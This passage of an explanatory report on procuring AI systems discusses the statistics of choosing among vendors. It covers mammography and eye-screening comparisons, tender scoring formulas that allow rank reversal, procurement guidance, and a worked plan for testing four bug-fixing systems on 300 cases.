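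Some buyers instead ask a panel to score written proposals for quality. Bartoš and Martinková simulated panels whose single-rater reliability ranged from 0.15 to 0.45, values typical of grant reviews. Under the normal model, choosing the top-rated bid with three raters captures 59 to 84% of the possible gain over a random choice. The buyer may gain much less, because raters can agree on a high score for a well-written proposal even when the system is poor.

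### Comparisons of commercial medical systems

The clearest example of a test followed by real use comes from Swedish breast screening. *External Evaluation of 3 Commercial Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Independent Assessment* (Salim, Wåhlin and colleagues, 2020) compared three commercial systems on past mammograms from 8,805 women, 739 of whom had cancer. Each system was set to clear 96.6% of healthy women, the same share as the radiologists who read the images first. At that setting, the systems detected 81.9%, 67.0% and 67.4% of the cancers.

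The winner led by 14.5 points, more than six standard errors, so it was almost certainly the best of the three on images like these. A buyer who chose among them at random would have lost an average of 9.8 points of sensitivity. Even 100 cancers would have been enough to pick the winner about 98% of the time. The study therefore gives a good estimate of regret, but only for these three products and this population.

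Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) then tested the winner in a trial, reported in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*. They say they chose it because it had come first in the 2020 comparison. They ran it alongside two radiologists on the mammograms of 55,581 women. One radiologist plus the AI found 261 cancers, two radiologists found 250, and the AI alone found 246. The system's maker, Lunit, helped fund the trial, but the funders had no role in its design or analysis.

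These results show that the chosen system worked well in use, but the trial did not include the two rejected systems, so it is unknown how much the clinic would have lost by choosing one of them.

Running the rejected systems on the stored images would only partly solve this. In the trial, doctors investigated women only after a radiologist or the chosen AI had flagged something. A rejected system might correctly flag a cancer that the radiologists and the chosen AI missed, and the trial's records would count it as a false alarm. Researchers would have to follow the women long enough to learn who developed cancer later.

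Rudnicka and colleagues' comparison is much larger, with about 200,000 screening visits, and all eight systems processed the same images. Sensitivity ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%, and the share of healthy patients wrongly flagged ranged from 13.5% to 69.5%. The most sensitive system also raised the most false alarms:

| System | Cases detected | Healthy patients flagged |
|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 69.5% |
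| EyeArt | 98.2% | 39.8% |
| Eyecheckup AI | 95.8% | 60.1% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 25.5% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 44.0% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 19.1% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 13.5% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 24.6% |

The best system depends on how many false alarms the buyer would accept to avoid one missed case. There were about seven patients without referable disease for every patient with it. At that ratio, MONA is best if the buyer would accept fewer than about 13 false alarms, EyeArt is best from there up to roughly 400, and NEC is best above that. None of the other five systems is best at any number of false alarms.

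Once the buyer has set that exchange rate, they can estimate regret well from the study, because it has enough data to make sampling error small. They cannot estimate the regret from leaving out the 17 products whose makers did not take part. The exchange rate also needs care, because most of the missed cases were of the mildest kind that the screening programme refers to hospital, and every system detected at least 95.8% of the most advanced cases.

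Part of the difference between systems comes from their settings. Six of the eight had a second approved threshold, at which they raised fewer alarms and detected fewer cases. A buyer should compare systems at the same false-alarm rate, as Salim and colleagues did, or test each system at every setting it might use.

Large comparisons of this kind are rare, at least in eye screening. Rudnicka and colleagues searched the literature and found only two earlier comparisons covering several vendors, only one of which named them.

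### How a scoring formula can change the winner

A buyer with perfect measurements can still lose the best bid when it combines quality with price. Many public buyers give full price points to the cheapest bid and fewer to the others in proportion. Suppose quality is worth up to 60 points and price up to 40, with

price points = 40 × lowest price / price

Bid A has a quality of 90 out of 100 and a price of 100. Bid B has a quality of 80 and a price of 80. A hopeless bid C then arrives, with a quality of 20 and a price of 50:

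| Bid | Quality points | Price points without C | Total without C | Price points with C | Total with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54 | 32 | 86 | 20 | 74 |
| B | 48 | 40 | 88 | 25 | 73 |
| C | 12 | – | – | 40 | 52 |

Adding C's bid changes the winner from B to A, although neither A nor B has changed its offer. A has 6 more quality points than B. B's advantage on price is 0.1 times the lowest price in the tender, so it falls from 8 points to 5 when C enters. Any third bid of C's quality priced below 60 makes A the winner, and C itself can never win. A supplier in A's position could therefore gain by persuading a friendly firm to submit a cheap, useless bid.

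Schotanus, van den Engh and colleagues (2022), in *Supplier selection with rank reversal in public tenders*, looked for such reversals in real Dutch tenders. They analyzed 211 suitable tenders, of which 162 used the formula above and 49 used a similar one. They calculated that adding a losing bid could change the winner in 19% of tenders with no minimum quality and in 8% of those with one. When they simulated removing the cheapest bid, the winner changed in about 2.4% of tenders.

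The 19% is the share of tenders that were vulnerable to a reversal, not the share in which one happened. To cause a reversal, the extra bids had to be on average 42% below the lowest real price. The Swedish Competition Authority (2009) concluded that reasonable changes in the lowest price would probably not alter most results, but it also found many tenders in which a marginal change to an irrelevant bid could. Schotanus and colleagues' simulations suggest that the risk depends on how much prices vary. Reversals almost disappeared when prices had a standard deviation of 5%, and more than doubled when it rose from 20% to 30%.

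Different formulas can pick different winners from the same bids. *A Comparative Study of Formulas for Choosing the Economically Most Advantageous Tender* (Stilger, Siderius and Van Raaij, 2017) applied 27 formulas to 382 tenders. Two formulas agreed on the winner in 62 to 100% of tenders, depending on the pair. In one tender, a bid with 75% quality cost 2.05 and a bid with 29% quality cost 1.97. Most formulas would choose the lower-quality bid only if price carried more than 90% of the weight. A formula that scales price scores from the cheapest bid to the most expensive would choose it once price carried 32%, because the 4% difference in price is then worth the full price score.

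### Scoring rules that ignore other bids

Reversals cannot happen if each bid's score depends only on its own quality and price. Stilger and colleagues list several such rules. Here are three of them applied to the example:

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality points + 40 × (150 − price) / 100; highest wins | 74 | 76 | 52 |
| Price − 1.5 × quality; lowest wins | −35 | −40 | 20 |
| Price / quality; lowest wins | 1.11 | 1.00 | 2.50 |

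B wins under all three rules, with or without C. The first rule uses a price range of 50 to 150 that the buyer sets in advance, so it works badly if the buyer misjudges the market. The third rule needs no preset price range, but it assumes that a product of twice the quality is worth twice the price, which may be false.

The second rule is the most useful when the buyer can measure an AI system's quality on the buyer's own work. It requires the buyer to state how much money a point of quality is worth. In this example, B wins if a point is worth between 0.5 and 2 units of price, A wins if it is worth more, and C wins if it is worth less. The software company from earlier values each point of accuracy at $20,000 a year, so it could subtract that amount per point from each bid's annual price. The bid with the lowest expected cost would then win.

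A minimum quality score also helps, provided the buyer removes bids that fall below it before calculating price scores. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Inform the market*, a guide to buying digital services, recommends a minimum based on technical merit. In the example, a minimum of 50 would exclude C, and B would win. A minimum would not protect against a cheap bid that just passes.

Buyers who treat measured quality as exact will tend to overpay for leads that are partly luck. Suppose one bid scores 2 points higher than another on 300 cases but costs $30,000 a year more. Taken at face value, the lead is worth $40,000 a year, so the more expensive bid wins. Under the assumptions of the worked plan below, the expected true lead is only 1.1 points, worth about $22,000 a year, so the cheaper bid is the better choice. Shrinking the scores can therefore change which bid wins when price is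 considered, even if the order of the scores stays the same.

### What official guidance asks for

The UK Government's *Guidance on Assessing Competitive Tenders* (2024), which covers public purchases in general, asks buyers to do "appropriate scenario-testing" of their scoring methods and weights. It warns that scoring prices against the cheapest bid can harm value for money. It also tells buyers of anything but basic goods to compare costs over the whole life of the purchase. For an AI system, those costs would include fees for each use and the staff time spent on false alarms.

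Scenario-testing checks part of the selection procedure. In an afternoon, a buyer can invent bids, including a cheap useless one, and see whether the formula picks the bid the buyer would want. But the guidance doesn't ask buyers to estimate how often their quality test would identify the best product, or how much they would lose when it failed. A buyer could satisfy the guidance with a sound formula and a quality test of just 20 cases.

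The Northern Ireland Department of Finance's *Sourcing Toolkit Section 3* (2026) lists fairness and a lower risk of complaints and legal challenges as the benefits of good evaluation. Both matter, but a fair test can still be too small to show which system is best. With only 20 cases, luck may decide who wins the contract, even if every bidder faces the same cases and has no grounds to complain.

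Under the UK guidance, buyers must assess bids by the method they published and cannot add main criteria or pass/fail tests partway through. A public buyer who may want a trial between two finalists should therefore include it in the tender documents, with the rule for deciding when to hold it.

### After the award

The winning supplier may fail to deliver what it promised. Stilger and colleagues describe a Dutch municipality that rejected its chosen supplier after the first delivery because the product lacked a promised feature. When the municipality applied its formula again to the two remaining bids, the original third-placed supplier beat the second. The second-placed supplier sued and lost, though the appeal court said the municipality should have made clear in advance what it would do. Scoring each bid independently of the others avoids this problem, because removing the winner then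 leaves the order of the rest unchanged.

The product may also change after the evaluation. Dembrower and colleagues tested version 1.1.6 of their system, with an alarm threshold set on 6,625 local examinations and kept fixed throughout the trial. A commercial buyer may receive a new version every few months, and the original test is little evidence of how later versions perform. Cleland and colleagues recommend offering to repeat head-to-head comparisons when new versions or vendors appear.

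A buyer can rerun its own test cases before accepting an update, provided it has kept the answers secret from the vendor. Suppose the old and new versions are both about 75% accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. If both versions run on the same 300 cases, the measured change in accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The rerun will usually detect a 5-point drop but may miss a 2-point drop. To make this check possible, the contract should require the vendor to give notice of updates and let the buyer keep the old version until the check is finished.

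Monitoring the chosen system shows whether it still meets the buyer's needs. A buyer who also gives the runner-up some of the work must check a random sample of the cases that neither system flagged to find any that both missed.

### A plan for 300 cases and four bids

Suppose the software company has 300 of its own past bugs with reliable tests, and four suppliers bid. It could proceed as follows:

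1. Before inviting bids, set the value of a point of accuracy, the minimum quality and the conditions for a trial. Test the scoring rule on invented bids.
2. Have each supplier submit one fixed version of its system. Run all four on the same 300 bugs, without giving the suppliers the bugs or the tests in advance.
3. Use all 300 results to choose. Shrink the differences between scores before setting them against price.
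4. Award the contract, or run a trial with the top two if it is likely to be worth its cost.

The table below assumes accuracies near 75% and errors with a correlation of 0.5 between systems, and applies the normal model to the choice on quality alone:

| Standard deviation of true accuracy | Probability of picking the best of four | Expected gain over a random choice | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
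| 1 point | 46% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 2 points | 61% | 1.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 4 points | 77% | 3.8 points | 0.4 points |

The company will quite often pick the wrong system, but the average loss (expected regret) is small, at about half a point or $10,000 a year. It stays below 0.6 points however much the four bids differ. These figures apply only if future bugs resemble the 300 in the test. They also leave out the loss from keeping a better product off the shortlist, which could easily be larger than the loss from error in the test.

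A trial is worth most when the finalists are close. Suppose the true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points, the top two bids cost the same and the contract lasts three years. A point of accuracy is then worth $60,000 in total. In the trial, both systems would attempt the same 1,000 new bugs, about five weeks' supply, and the company would choose on the combined evidence:

| Leader's margin on the 300 bugs | Chance that it is better than the runner-up | Expected gain from a trial | Value over three years |
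|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.60 points | $36,000 |
| 3 bugs | 62% | 0.36 points | $22,000 |
| 6 bugs | 73% | 0.20 points | $12,000 |
| 12 bugs | 88% | 0.05 points | $3,000 |

If running the second system and checking its repairs would add $10,000 to the company's costs, the trial is worthwhile for a lead of up to about 6 bugs. With a lead of 12, the company should sign the contract without a trial. When prices differ, the trial is most valuable if the two bids are nearly equal after allowing for price, even if one system is clearly more accurate.

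The company may still want a trial after a clear win if it doubts that the old bugs represent its current work. It should then use new bugs as they arrive, without letting either supplier choose them, and keep both systems at the versions it tested.
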